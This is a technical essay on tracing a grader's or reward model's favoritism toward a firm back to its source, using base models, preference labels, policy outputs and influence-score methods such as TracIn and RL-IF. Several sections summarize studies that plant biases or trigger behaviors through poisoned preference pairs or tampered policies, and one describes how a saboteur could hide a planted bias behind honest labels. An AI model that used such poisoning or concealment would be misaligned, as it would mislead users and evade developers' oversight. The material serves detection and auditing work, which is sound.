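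In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data shrank the gap, which mostly disappeared at around 100,000. But reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

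These experiments measured one-word answers about values, not preferences between companies or countries. Base models do have such preferences. In the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, Western industrialized countries had an average bias score of +0.277. A reward model would probably inherit some of this bias, but neither study tested that.

An investigator could use the same design to test for a preference for firm X. In a hypothetical example, the investigator trains four small reward models, using two base models and two sets of labels. The table gives each model's score gap in favor of firm X, divided by the standard deviation of that model's scores to make the gaps comparable.

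| Base model | Original labels | Labels from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Original base | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Different base | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Changing the base model removes 0.18 of the gap with either set of labels, while changing the labels removes 0.10 with either base model. Most of this bias therefore comes from the base model, and the labels added to it. The two effects would be harder to separate in real results, since a base model can affect how strongly a reward model learns from particular labels.

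Saved checkpoints of the original reward model could give a clue with less work. An inherited preference would likely be strongest early in training, as in the Llama and Gemma runs, while one learned from labels would likely grow as training goes on.

### Preference labels

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looked in the training labels for the source of reward models' biases toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery, and vagueness. Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection often preferred answers that a language model had rewritten to have more of one of these features. The researchers then examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Annotators had chosen the answer with list formatting in 65.5 percent of the pairs where only one answer used it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4 percent of the pairs where only one used jargon.

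Even the smaller imbalance could produce a consistent preference. Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, a reward model could match the 54.4 percent by scoring the one with jargon $\ln(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$ higher. It would then prefer jargon in *every* otherwise equal pair, even though the annotators chose it only slightly more than half the time. The same would happen if annotators slightly favored answers that name firm X.

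On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. So when little else differed, people mildly disliked these features, while the reward model clearly favored them. The reward model is therefore unlikely to have simply learned what people like.

The imbalances are only circumstantial evidence that the labels caused the biases. The researchers also trained the reward models further on examples in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for list formatting and flattery. New labels can therefore weaken a bias, but they might also weaken one that came from the base model, so a successful repair doesn't show where the bias came from.

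*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that labels can teach favoritism toward a named party. It added preference pairs that promoted or disparaged targets such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell to two public datasets, where they made up between 1 and 5 percent of the data. In one dataset, the share of cases in which reward models preferred favorable mentions of the targets to the original good answers rose from 30.5 percent without the added pairs to 95.2 percent with them. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8 percent, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the change. The models are old, but they learned from pairs of answers in much the same way as the newer reward models described above.

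The investigator can find the training pairs in which only one answer names firm X, calculate how often that answer won, and compare that rate with the rates for rival firms.

### The policy that wrote the answers

Annotators may also choose answers that name firm X because those answers are better. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how this can teach a reward model a bias that none of the annotators have.

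The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write two kinds of answers when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The other avoided the word but was unhelpful and often told the user to do something harmful. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Only the chosen answer had the bias toward mentioning "AI" in 41.21 percent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 0.12 percent.

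When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. Human annotators also produced lopsided pairs, with 36.05 percent in one direction and 1.31 percent in the other.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels learned to favor the word "AI". In the keyword test described earlier, which used pairs of otherwise similar answers, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher 76.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent.

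The reward model could also pass the bias on to policies that had never linked the word "AI" to quality. In two such policies, the share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent. These increases are much smaller than the first policy's, which suggests that much of that policy's increase came from its own habits.

Four external reward models that had not learned from this policy's answers were also tested. In the keyword test, they scored the version with "AI" higher only 12.9 to 30.3 percent of the time. But when they scored answers the policy had written, all four gave higher average scores to the ones with "AI". One gave answers with the word an average of 6.43, compared with −0.11 for answers without it. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers therefore still made the word more common. Here the grader had no bias to trace, so the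 investigator would have to look at the policy's earlier training.

The same method increased promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike when the researchers trained policies to write better answers while promoting those brands. In these tests, they used a reward model to pick the best of up to 16 answers and didn't train the policy further.

The researchers deliberately made the difference in quality extreme. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. The researchers say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. It could plausibly happen in the earlier coding example, where firm X's better documentation helps the policy write better code.

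A biased annotator and a policy like this one leave the same imbalance in the preference data. To tell them apart, the investigator can show the original annotators pairs that differ only in the firm's name. If the annotators still prefer firm X, they are biased. Otherwise, the answers that named firm X probably had some other advantage. The jargon result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* may be an example of this second case. People favored jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the original training data, where it may have come with other things that annotators liked.

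### When attribution to single examples works again

If the bias came from the labels, the investigator may be able to find the pairs responsible. A reward model usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so removing one leaves the others unchanged, whereas removing a rollout from reinforcement learning can change every later rollout.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's bias can be traced to individual training labels. The researchers trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs, flipping some labels to favor longer answers in one experiment and flattering answers in another. They estimated how much each pair had worsened the model's performance on a small, carefully chosen validation set. A randomly chosen flipped pair ranked above a randomly chosen unflipped one 80 percent of the time for length and 71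 percent for flattery (chance would be 50 percent). In the original data, without the flipped labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

The validation set has to target the suspected bias. For firm X, it could contain pairs in which the better answer recommends a rival and the worse one recommends firm X. As few as 50 pairs were enough in the length experiment, but using a validation set from a different dataset lowered the 80 percent figure to 62 percent. An investigator who doesn't know which party is favored wouldn't know which pairs to write.

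This method can mislead if the bias didn't come from the preference data. Some preference pair will always have the highest influence score, so it will look like the main cause even if the reward model inherited its preference for firm X from pretraining. Deleting that pair and retraining would leave most of the preference in place. To find the real source, the investigator would have to search the base model's pretraining data, which is much larger and may belong to another company. If the bias is in a judge's prompt, there is no training example to find, but the investigator can delete the suspicious sentence and score the answers again.

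The labels may come from a judge. When Ding and colleagues used a judge with an altered rubric to label preference data, policies trained on those labels also changed their behavior. An investigator who traced such a change to individual labels would still have to check the rubric of the judge that produced them.

Responsibility also depends on the origin. An annotator or data vendor may be responsible for biased labels, and whoever approved a rubric may be responsible for its contents. If the bias was inherited, perhaps nobody chose the preference, but the grader's developer chose the base model and could have tested it. OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly" and doesn't explain in its account why the personality reward favored them. If a reward had favored a government, people would want to know where the preference came from.

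### Telling planting from accident

A swap test gives the same result whether or not someone planted the bias. To investigate whether someone did, the investigator can first try to rebuild the grader from its documented base model, data and settings. If the grader used in training has a preference that several rebuilt graders lack, something undocumented probably went into the original. If the rebuilt graders all share the preference, the cause is among the documented ingredients, though someone may have planted it there.

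The breadth of the preference also matters. A grader that favors most famous firms may have picked this up from pretraining. A strong preference for one obscure firm is more suspicious, especially if the base model doesn't share it and the firm's products are no better than its rivals'.

The investigator should check who supplied the labels and when. Suppose one annotator labeled 2 percent of all the pairs but 60 percent of those in which a clearly worse answer that named firm X won. Careless mistakes would be spread more evenly across annotators. The annotator might still sincerely like firm X, so proving that the bias was planted would require further evidence, such as a payment or a message. The text of the pairs may not help much, because the answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues planted closely resembled the ordinary good ones.

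A rubric's edit history shows who changed it, what reason they gave and which tests they ran. An edit that names firm X without a good reason is strong evidence against whoever made it. A subtler edit is harder to judge. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the language model that rewrote the rubrics had no information that its edits would distort the judge's preferences. A person could be in the same position if someone else had chosen the examples the new rubric was meant to handle.

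Honest labels don't rule out a planted bias either. A saboteur could train the policy to write its best answers when it promotes firm X, as the researchers did in *Alignment Tampering*. Unbiased annotators would then prefer those answers for their quality, and a grader trained on their labels could learn to favor firm X. The investigator would find nothing wrong with the annotators or their instructions, and would need the training records of the policy that wrote the answers.

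## Scoring individual episodes by their influence

Suppose the investigator knows that a grader favors firm X and has a log of 460,000 rollouts that the grader scored. Some of those rollouts probably did more than others to teach the model the preference, and identifying them could help the investigator decide which prompts to remove or which environment to repair. An influence score estimates how much a single rollout changed a measurable behavior of the model, such as how readily it recommends firm X.

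### How TracIn scores a training item

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the method that most of the work below builds on. TracIn uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity has one number for each of the model's parameters, and each number shows how a small change in that parameter would change the quantity.

Training on an item $z$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $\ell$ on that item. If $f$ is the behavior of interest and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, $f$ changes by about

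$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \, \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. TracIn sums this quantity over all the updates that used $z$. To study favoritism, the investigator can set $f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(X \mid q)$, the log-probability that the policy recommends firm X when asked a test question $q$. A positive score then means $z$ made the recommendation more likely.

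The sum has a clear interpretation only if each update uses one item. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, calls this unrealistic because such training would be far too slow. In practice, investigators compute the inner products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate.

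### What the advantage adds

In reinforcement learning, the score also depends on the rollout's advantage. Leaving aside the limits on update size and the penalty for drifting, the score of rollout $y_i$ for prompt $x_i$ is

$$I_i = \eta \, A_i \; \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The inner product measures whether making this rollout more likely would also make the policy recommend firm X more often. Multiplying by the advantage $A_i$ accounts for whether training pushed the rollout's probability up or down, and how strongly.

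Suppose that, in the earlier example of four answers, a single parameter controls whether the policy names firm X, and the policy currently names it half the time. The inner product is then +0.25 for answers that name the firm and −0.25 for answers that don't. The table leaves out the learning rate.

| Answer | Names firm X | Inner product | Score, graded on quality alone | Score with the bonus for firm X |
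|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | yes | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.34 |
| 3 | no | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.34 |
| 4 | yes | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.11 |

When the grader rewards only quality, the scores add up to zero. With the bonus, all four scores are positive, and half of their total comes from answers that never mention firm X. Training discouraged those answers, which made naming the firm more likely.

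These scores hold the other advantages fixed, but GRPO calculates each advantage from the whole group. Without answer 2, the group's mean and standard deviation would have been different, and the total push would have fallen by 0.28 instead of 0.34. So even within one update, an influence score only approximates the effect of removing a rollout.

### One round at a time

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO calculates advantages using a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn from a given situation. In each round, the policy collects a batch of records and trains on it several times before collecting a new one. Hu and colleagues ask only how each record contributed to the change in the policy during its own round. Because the batch doesn't change within a round, they don't have to account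 for how one record alters later data.

They use two targets. The action target is the log-probability of a particular action $a$ in a particular situation $s$, much like the probability of recommending firm X. The return target measures progress toward higher reward:

$$f_{\text{return}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum covers the $N$ records in the round's batch, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated advantage of taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The target rises when the policy makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

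The records that did the most harm to the return target had inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, these records included bad moves with positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. Hu and colleagues checked the advantages against averages of the rewards that had followed the same moves, and found that many of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign and a large error.

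Filtering out records with negative scores let the policy match standard training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds, depending on the task. Filtering at random did worse than standard training, so the scores did help identify harmful records. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the effect of removing several records isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

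In a driving simulator, the action target showed how a policy learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mostly from situations that resembled the target. Once learning had nearly finished, most scores were close to zero and were largely noise. If favoritism toward firm X develops similarly, scores from the end of training would be little help in finding its cause, and the investigator would need checkpoints from the period when the favoritism was rising.

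### Following a push through later rounds

A score based on one round can miss a record's later effects. Liu and colleagues, who developed RL-IF, found records in a simulated moon landing that looked harmful within their own round but improved the policy several rounds later. RL-IF therefore estimates the leave-one-out quantity defined at the start, $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, at the end of a stretch of training. Its sign is the reverse of TracIn's here. A negative value means that the rollout strengthened the preference, because the preference would be weaker without it.

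The method follows $\Delta$, the estimated difference between the parameters without the rollout and the parameters with it. Right after the update that used the rollout, this difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

where $b$ is the number of items in the update. Each update in a later round then changes the difference to

$$\Delta_{\text{after}} = M\, \Delta_{\text{before}} + S\, \Delta_{\text{start}}$$

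Here $\Delta_{\text{before}}$ is the difference just before the update, $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the difference at the start of the round, and $M$ and $S$ are matrices. The two terms represent different ways in which the missing rollout affects later training:

- **Optimization.** The altered policy would respond differently to the same data. The matrix is $M = I - \frac{\eta}{b}H$, where $H$ describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. If $\frac{\eta}{b}H$ equals 0.1 in some direction, each update shrinks the difference in that direction by 10 percent. After 20 updates, only 12 percent of it remains, while TracIn would still give the rollout full credit.
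- **Sampling.** The altered policy would write different rollouts. For each later rollout, $S$ combines how much more or less likely the altered policy would have been to write it with how that rollout changed the parameters. This term applies only from the next round on, because the batch for the current round already exists.

At the end, RL-IF multiplies $\Delta$ by the gradient of $f$. Liu and colleagues found a way to run the calculation backward from the end of training, so one pass scores all the rollouts.

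To test the scores, they removed random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained, letting the altered policy collect new data. They then correlated each subset's total score with the actual change. On the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, the rank correlations were 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn and 0.192 and 0.218 for RL-IF. RL-IF was clearly better, but a rank correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4 to 5 percent of the variation in ranks. Some of the remaining variation may be noise from retraining, which Liu and colleagues reduced by averaging 32 runs per subset.

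The sampling term made almost no difference on the robots but seemed to matter more in FrozenLake. The full method's scores had a correlation of 0.687 with the effect of removing single records, compared with 0.461 without the sampling term and 0.538 for TracIn. The two lower figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking is uncertain.

### Filtering rollouts from language models

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, trained language models to reason and scored each whole episode by its influence on the likelihood of a set of validation answers that people preferred. Before each PPO update, they discarded episodes that pushed the model away from those answers and gave more weight to those that pushed it most strongly toward them. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of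 45 comparisons. Episodes that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were more common among those it discarded.

A similar filter could weaken favoritism if the validation answers treated firms evenly. Scoring took about 0.12 seconds per episode with the smallest model. At that speed, scoring the 460,000 rollouts in the example would take about 15 hours, though a larger model would take longer.

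A filter can improve performance even if some of the episodes it removes are harmless, so better performance after filtering doesn't establish that each score was right. An investigator who blames a particular episode needs that episode's score to be accurate.

### Replaying the log or collecting new data

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened without a particular rollout. In replay, the investigator removes the rollout's effect on the model and trains the altered model on the same later data as before. In recollection, the altered model generates its own later rollouts, and training continues on those. The two methods give the same answer for supervised training on a fixed dataset but can differ for reinforcement learning, where recollection usually comes closer to what people mean when they ask what caused the favoritism.

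For very small changes to a rollout's weight, Rege proves that

$$I^{\text{recollect}} = \mathbb{E}\left[I^{\text{replay}}\right] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c)$$

The average covers all the ways training could have continued after the rollout. Each $c$ is one such continuation, $\dot{Q}(c)$ is how fast its probability changes with the rollout's weight, and $F(c)$ is the final behavior it leads to. Replay leaves out the entire sum.

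More replaying can't fill the gap in general. In Rege's proof, the first round sets a number $\theta$, which was 0 in the original run. The environment then produces a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and a 0 otherwise, and this result alone determines the final behavior. Because $\theta$ was 0, the original probability was 50 percent for any value of $\gamma$. Replay always reproduces the recorded result, so it finds no effect from changing $\theta$. But a slight increase in $\theta$ would have changed the probability of a 1 by about $\gamma/4$ times the increase. An investigator could know the original probability of every continuation, replay the altered model through each, and still learn nothing about $\gamma$.

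Rege also gives conditions under which logged data are enough:

- The model influences later data only through its own actions, and the investigator knows how likely it was to take each one.
- The investigator knows the exact update rule and can calculate the final behavior from the available information.
- The original model could have produced any continuation that the altered model might produce.

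The investigator can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce it. Ordinary language model training can come close to meeting these conditions, since the developer chooses the prompts and can log the probabilities. The conditions fail if the model also scores its own answers in a way the investigator can't reproduce, because the altered model might score the same text differently.

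Even when the conditions hold, a developer usually has the log of only one run, while Rege's result concerns the probabilities of all possible runs. Reweighting can also become unstable. Suppose removing a batch of suspect rollouts typically changed the probability of each later rollout by 1 percent, up or down. After a million independent rollouts, a typical recorded run would have a combined weight of around $10^{-22}$, even though the weights average 1 over all possible runs. Nearly all of that average would come from extremely rare runs that the developer almost certainly didn't record.

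### A two-round example with a biased grader

Rege also proves that replay and recollection can give answers with opposite signs. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. The following hypothetical example uses the same update rule, with firm X and an equally good rival as the options. The grader always gives a reward of 1 for recommending firm X, but for recommending the rival it gives 1 only 90 percent of the time and 0 otherwise.

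If $p$ is the probability of recommending firm X and $R$ is the reward, recommending firm X changes the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $+\eta R/p$, and recommending the rival changes them by $-\eta R/(1-p)$. The policy starts at $p = 0.25$. In round one it recommends firm X, earns the reward and, with step size $\eta \approx 0.275$, moves to $p = 0.50$. Round two uses a much larger step size, $\eta = 1.5$.

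To find out what the first rollout contributed, the investigator removes it, so the policy enters round two at 0.25 instead of 0.50.

| What happens in round two | Chance in the original run | Chance with the altered policy | Final $p$ in the original run | Final $p$ without the first rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends X, reward 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Recommends the rival, reward 1 | 45% | 67.5% | 0.047 | 0.043 |
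| Recommends the rival, reward 0 | 5% | 7.5% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The average final $p$ in the original run is 0.523. Replay keeps the original chances and gives an average of 0.528 without the first rollout, so that rollout appears to have slightly reduced the favoritism. Recollection uses the altered policy's chances and gives 0.296, so by this measure the rollout raised the probability of recommending firm X by 23 percentage points.

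Replay goes wrong because the update rule divides by the probability of the choice. The altered policy is only half as likely to recommend firm X in round two, so when it does, the update is larger, which more than offsets the loss of the first round. Replay includes this larger update but doesn't adjust for how much less often it would occur.

### When the difference is small

Leaving out the sampling term hardly changed the scores in Liu and colleagues' robot experiments, but this doesn't contradict Rege's result. Their comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Rege shows what can happen in general. Rege also proves that with a small enough learning rate, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy isn't close to certain of either choice. The sampling term seemed more useful in FrozenLake,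 where the learning rate was 50 times as high as in the robot experiments.

Even with small steps, though, the gap can become large over a long run. Suppose GRPO compares eight equally good answers per prompt and the grader gives a small bonus for naming firm X. In a policy with one parameter, the average push toward naming the firm is about 4.2 times as strong when the policy names it in 10 percent of answers as when it names it in 2 percent, mostly because more groups contain both answers that name the firm and answers that don't. An early rollout that raises the rate slightly therefore makes each later step raise it by more.

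By the time the rate has grown from 2 to 10 percent, the rollout's effect on the log-odds has therefore also grown about 4.2-fold. If the rate had started at 0.1 percent, the effect would have grown about 80-fold. Replay misses all of this growth because the advantages in each recorded group sum to zero and so can't amplify the original difference. A test over two rounds would barely detect the growth. This calculation leaves out everything else that happens in a real model, but it suggests that replay is least reliable for the early rollouts that started a rare preference.

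### Choosing the target, checkpoints and storage

The log-probability of recommending firm X can rise because the policy has learned to name specific products in general. Subtracting the log-probability of recommending a comparable rival fixes this:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(X \mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid q)\right]$$

The $n$ test questions should come from the setting where users noticed the favoritism, such as advice to small businesses. A rollout that raises the probability of both firms equally scores zero.

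The score also has to match the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates. Many developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient according to its recent size. Suppose a rollout's gradient is (1, 0.01) and the target's is (−0.1, 5). Their inner product is −0.05, but if the optimizer scales both entries of the rollout's gradient to 1, the inner product becomes +4.9. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that errors of this type, which come from the training configuration, were the largest it studied, and developed a version of the score for AdamW. Much of the remaining error depended on the learning rate and the length of training. The study covered supervised training, so its corrections may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning.

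Liu and colleagues also applied RL-IF to a language model, in a run of 300 rounds with 32 updates each. Saving a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model after every update of such a run, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 134 terabytes. They instead trained a small set of added parameters and scored rollouts in windows of two rounds. This makes the calculation practical, but two-round windows can't capture an effect that builds up over hundreds of rounds.

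Storing the gradients is an even bigger problem, because one full gradient for each of the 460,000 rollouts would take about 6.4 petabytes. Hu and colleagues calculate the inner products directly and evaluate them only at the start of each round, but the whole calculation has to run again if the investigator later suspects a different firm. Nautiyal used compressed sketches of the gradients, which take less space and can be used for several targets. The targeted scores still call for caution, because in those tests on a planted behavior, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target, often worked as well.

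Many of these methods are meant to improve training, so they measure influence on reward, which can be seriously misleading when studying favoritism. If the grader gives a bonus for naming firm X, rollouts that praise the firm get positive advantages and count as helpful under the return target. Hu and colleagues could recognize inaccurate advantages in FrozenLake because reaching the goal was what the designers wanted. With a biased grader, further rollouts scored by the same grader would confirm the biased advantages. A filter based on those advantages could keep the praise and discard fair answers, making the favoritism worse.

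## Whether episode scores find a planted cause

In a real case of favoritism, nobody knows which rollouts taught the preference, so the investigator can't check whether those rollouts got the highest influence scores. Nautiyal planted a behavior with a known cause and tested whether attribution methods could find that cause. This is the most direct test so far of episode scoring under GRPO, but the planted behavior was a nonsense reply to a nonsense word, which favors no party.

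### The planted behavior

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A supervised warm-up on ten examples linked the made-up word "frobnitz" in a prompt to the made-up reply "QZXBT". GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts each, or about 16,000 in all. During the first 200 steps, the training code picked half of the rollouts at random and added 8 to the reward of any that contained QZXBT. Judging by the chance rates Nautiyal reports, about 1,400 to 1,500 rollouts per run received the bonus. The methods had to find these rollouts. Retraining in a closely matched setup had already confirmed that such rollouts strengthened the habit.

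Nautiyal did this three times with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The three final policies wrote QZXBT in answer to 100, 40 and 70 percent of 20 test prompts that contained "frobnitz" but didn't ask for that reply.

The design makes the task easier than a real investigation would be. Nautiyal deliberately confined the cause to a short early period so that there would be something for the method to find. In practice, a biased grader would more likely give its bonus throughout training.

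### Scores for whole steps

The first test used one combined gradient per step, so all 16 rollouts in a step got the same score. Each method ranked all the rollouts in the log. A method's precision is the share of bonus rollouts among its top picks, counting as many picks as there are bonus rollouts. The table gives the precision for the three runs in order.

| Ranking method | Whole run | First 200 steps only |
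|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the target | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| TRAK-style, which discounts directions common to many gradients | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| Gradient size, with no target | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Random order | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
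| Expected by chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |

Over the whole run, the targeted methods did four to five times better than chance. But so did gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, and it beat every targeted method in two of the three runs.

Gradient size works here because groups whose rewards are all equal don't affect a GRPO update, while dividing by the standard deviation gives all other groups advantages of a similar size. The bonus made rewards within groups unequal in the first 200 steps, so those steps had larger gradients. The methods found the steps in which the policy was learning something, and would have done so whatever it was learning.

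Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have beaten every method in the "whole run" column. Within those steps, every method did about as well as random order. Roughly half of the rollouts in each early step had received the bonus, so even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58. An investigator who wants to know when favoritism toward firm X arose can find out with less work by testing the saved checkpoints.

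### Scores for single rollouts

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using new answers from the checkpoint at step 100. Each test pair had two answers to the same prompt, one with QZXBT and one without, and the test measured how often a method scored the one with QZXBT higher. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. A text search would also get 1, so this is easier than finding which rollouts caused the habit, but it does check whether a rollout's gradient reflects the behavior.

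By step 100, between 82 and 93 percent of the answers contained QZXBT, so the policy gave answers without it a low probability. Any score that tracks how typical an answer is, which Nautiyal calls fluency, will then seem to detect QZXBT. In the third run, the average log-probability per token, which uses no gradients, scored 0.724. Gradient size scored 0.721, and the similarity between the rollout's gradient and the target scored 0.669. Similarly, once the policy recommends firm X nine times out of ten, a score that only tracks how typical an answer is will seem to detect favoritism.

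To reduce this problem, Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict within a group. The target came from two sentences that were identical except that one had QZXBT where the other had a neutral word. In the table, "direction" is the similarity between a rollout's gradient and this target.

| Run | Direction (95% interval) | Gradient size (95% interval) | Direction, with fresh answers |
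|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) | not reported |

Only gradient size separated the answers in the first run, only direction did in the second, and both did in the third. When the same method was applied to a fresh set of answers from the second run's checkpoint, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction must clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it didn't do so in any of the three runs.

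The intervals did not reflect this because they cover only the variation within one set of generated answers, not the differences between sets or between training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, because the same data can produce different models, attribution should predict how the data affect the whole distribution of possible models. That would help an investigator who wants to repair an environment before the next run, but it is less useful for explaining why one particular model favors firm X.

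### Scores for single tokens

Nautiyal compared the gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone with two targets. In all three runs, it was more similar to the target built from places where the policy had actually written QZXBT, with cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the target that put QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The policy usually wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, so the second target described a different situation. An investigator who relied on its negative similarity in the third run might have cleared the rollouts that taught the behavior.

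An earlier version of Nautiyal's code had a more basic fault. To save space, it kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which cover about 43 tokens of the vocabulary and none of the planted tokens. The corrected version adds every entry, with a pseudorandom sign, to one of 65,536 running totals. This roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.

The signal probably disappears in whole-rollout scores because QZXBT is a small part of a long answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in supervised training. The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model made-up facts, each stated in up to 50 documents, and tested how well attribution methods found the documents behind an answer. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient comparison averaged over all tokens found 1 percent of the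 right documents. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30 percent.

Changing the gradient helped as well. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the usual gradient, which nearly vanishes when the model already gives the token a high probability. At $p = 0.99$ it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient on the right. Using log-odds together with the ten best tokens found all of the right documents. In reinforcement learning, however, the GRPO update uses the usual gradient. If the policy already gave firm X's name a very high probability, that token contributed little to the update, and a log-odds score would overstate its contribution. The log-odds score may still be better at finding text about the firm.

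Token scores could therefore help when a model shows favoritism by naming a firm. The investigator could score the tokens that name firm X, and the praise around them, separately from the rest of the answer. But QZXBT is a single token with no other use, whereas a firm's name may span several tokens and often appears for good reasons. Some alignment was also likely because both gradients in Nautiyal's comparison came from writing the same word. Nautiyal calls the result a lead and did not test whether it can rank rollouts by how much the model learned from them.

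Token scores seem less likely to find favoritism by omission. If the policy learns to leave a rival out of its lists, the rollouts that taught this contain no token for the rival. A softened tone may also be hard to find, because its effect may be spread over many words. Yu and colleagues' second task, learning rules for sorting objects, may be a milder version of this problem. Useful evidence covered more tokens in that task, and the methods did worse.

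### How to judge an attribution claim

Suppose someone reports that 500 particular rollouts taught a model to favor firm X. Nautiyal's checklist for attribution studies suggests how to test the claim:

1. Check that the rollouts, checkpoints and gradients come from one run, and that the stored gradients cover the relevant parameters. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the two runs' files, so it had to be thrown out.
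2. Calculate what chance would give and what a perfect method could achieve with the same log. If the two are close, a good result is impossible and a bad one means little.
3. Rank the same rollouts by gradient size, with no target.
4. Build the target from answers in which the policy actually recommended firm X.
5. Compare rollouts for the same prompt, and adjust for how probable the policy found each one.
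6. Repeat the scoring on fresh answers and, if the budget allows, on new training runs with different seeds.

I would add a text search to the third step.

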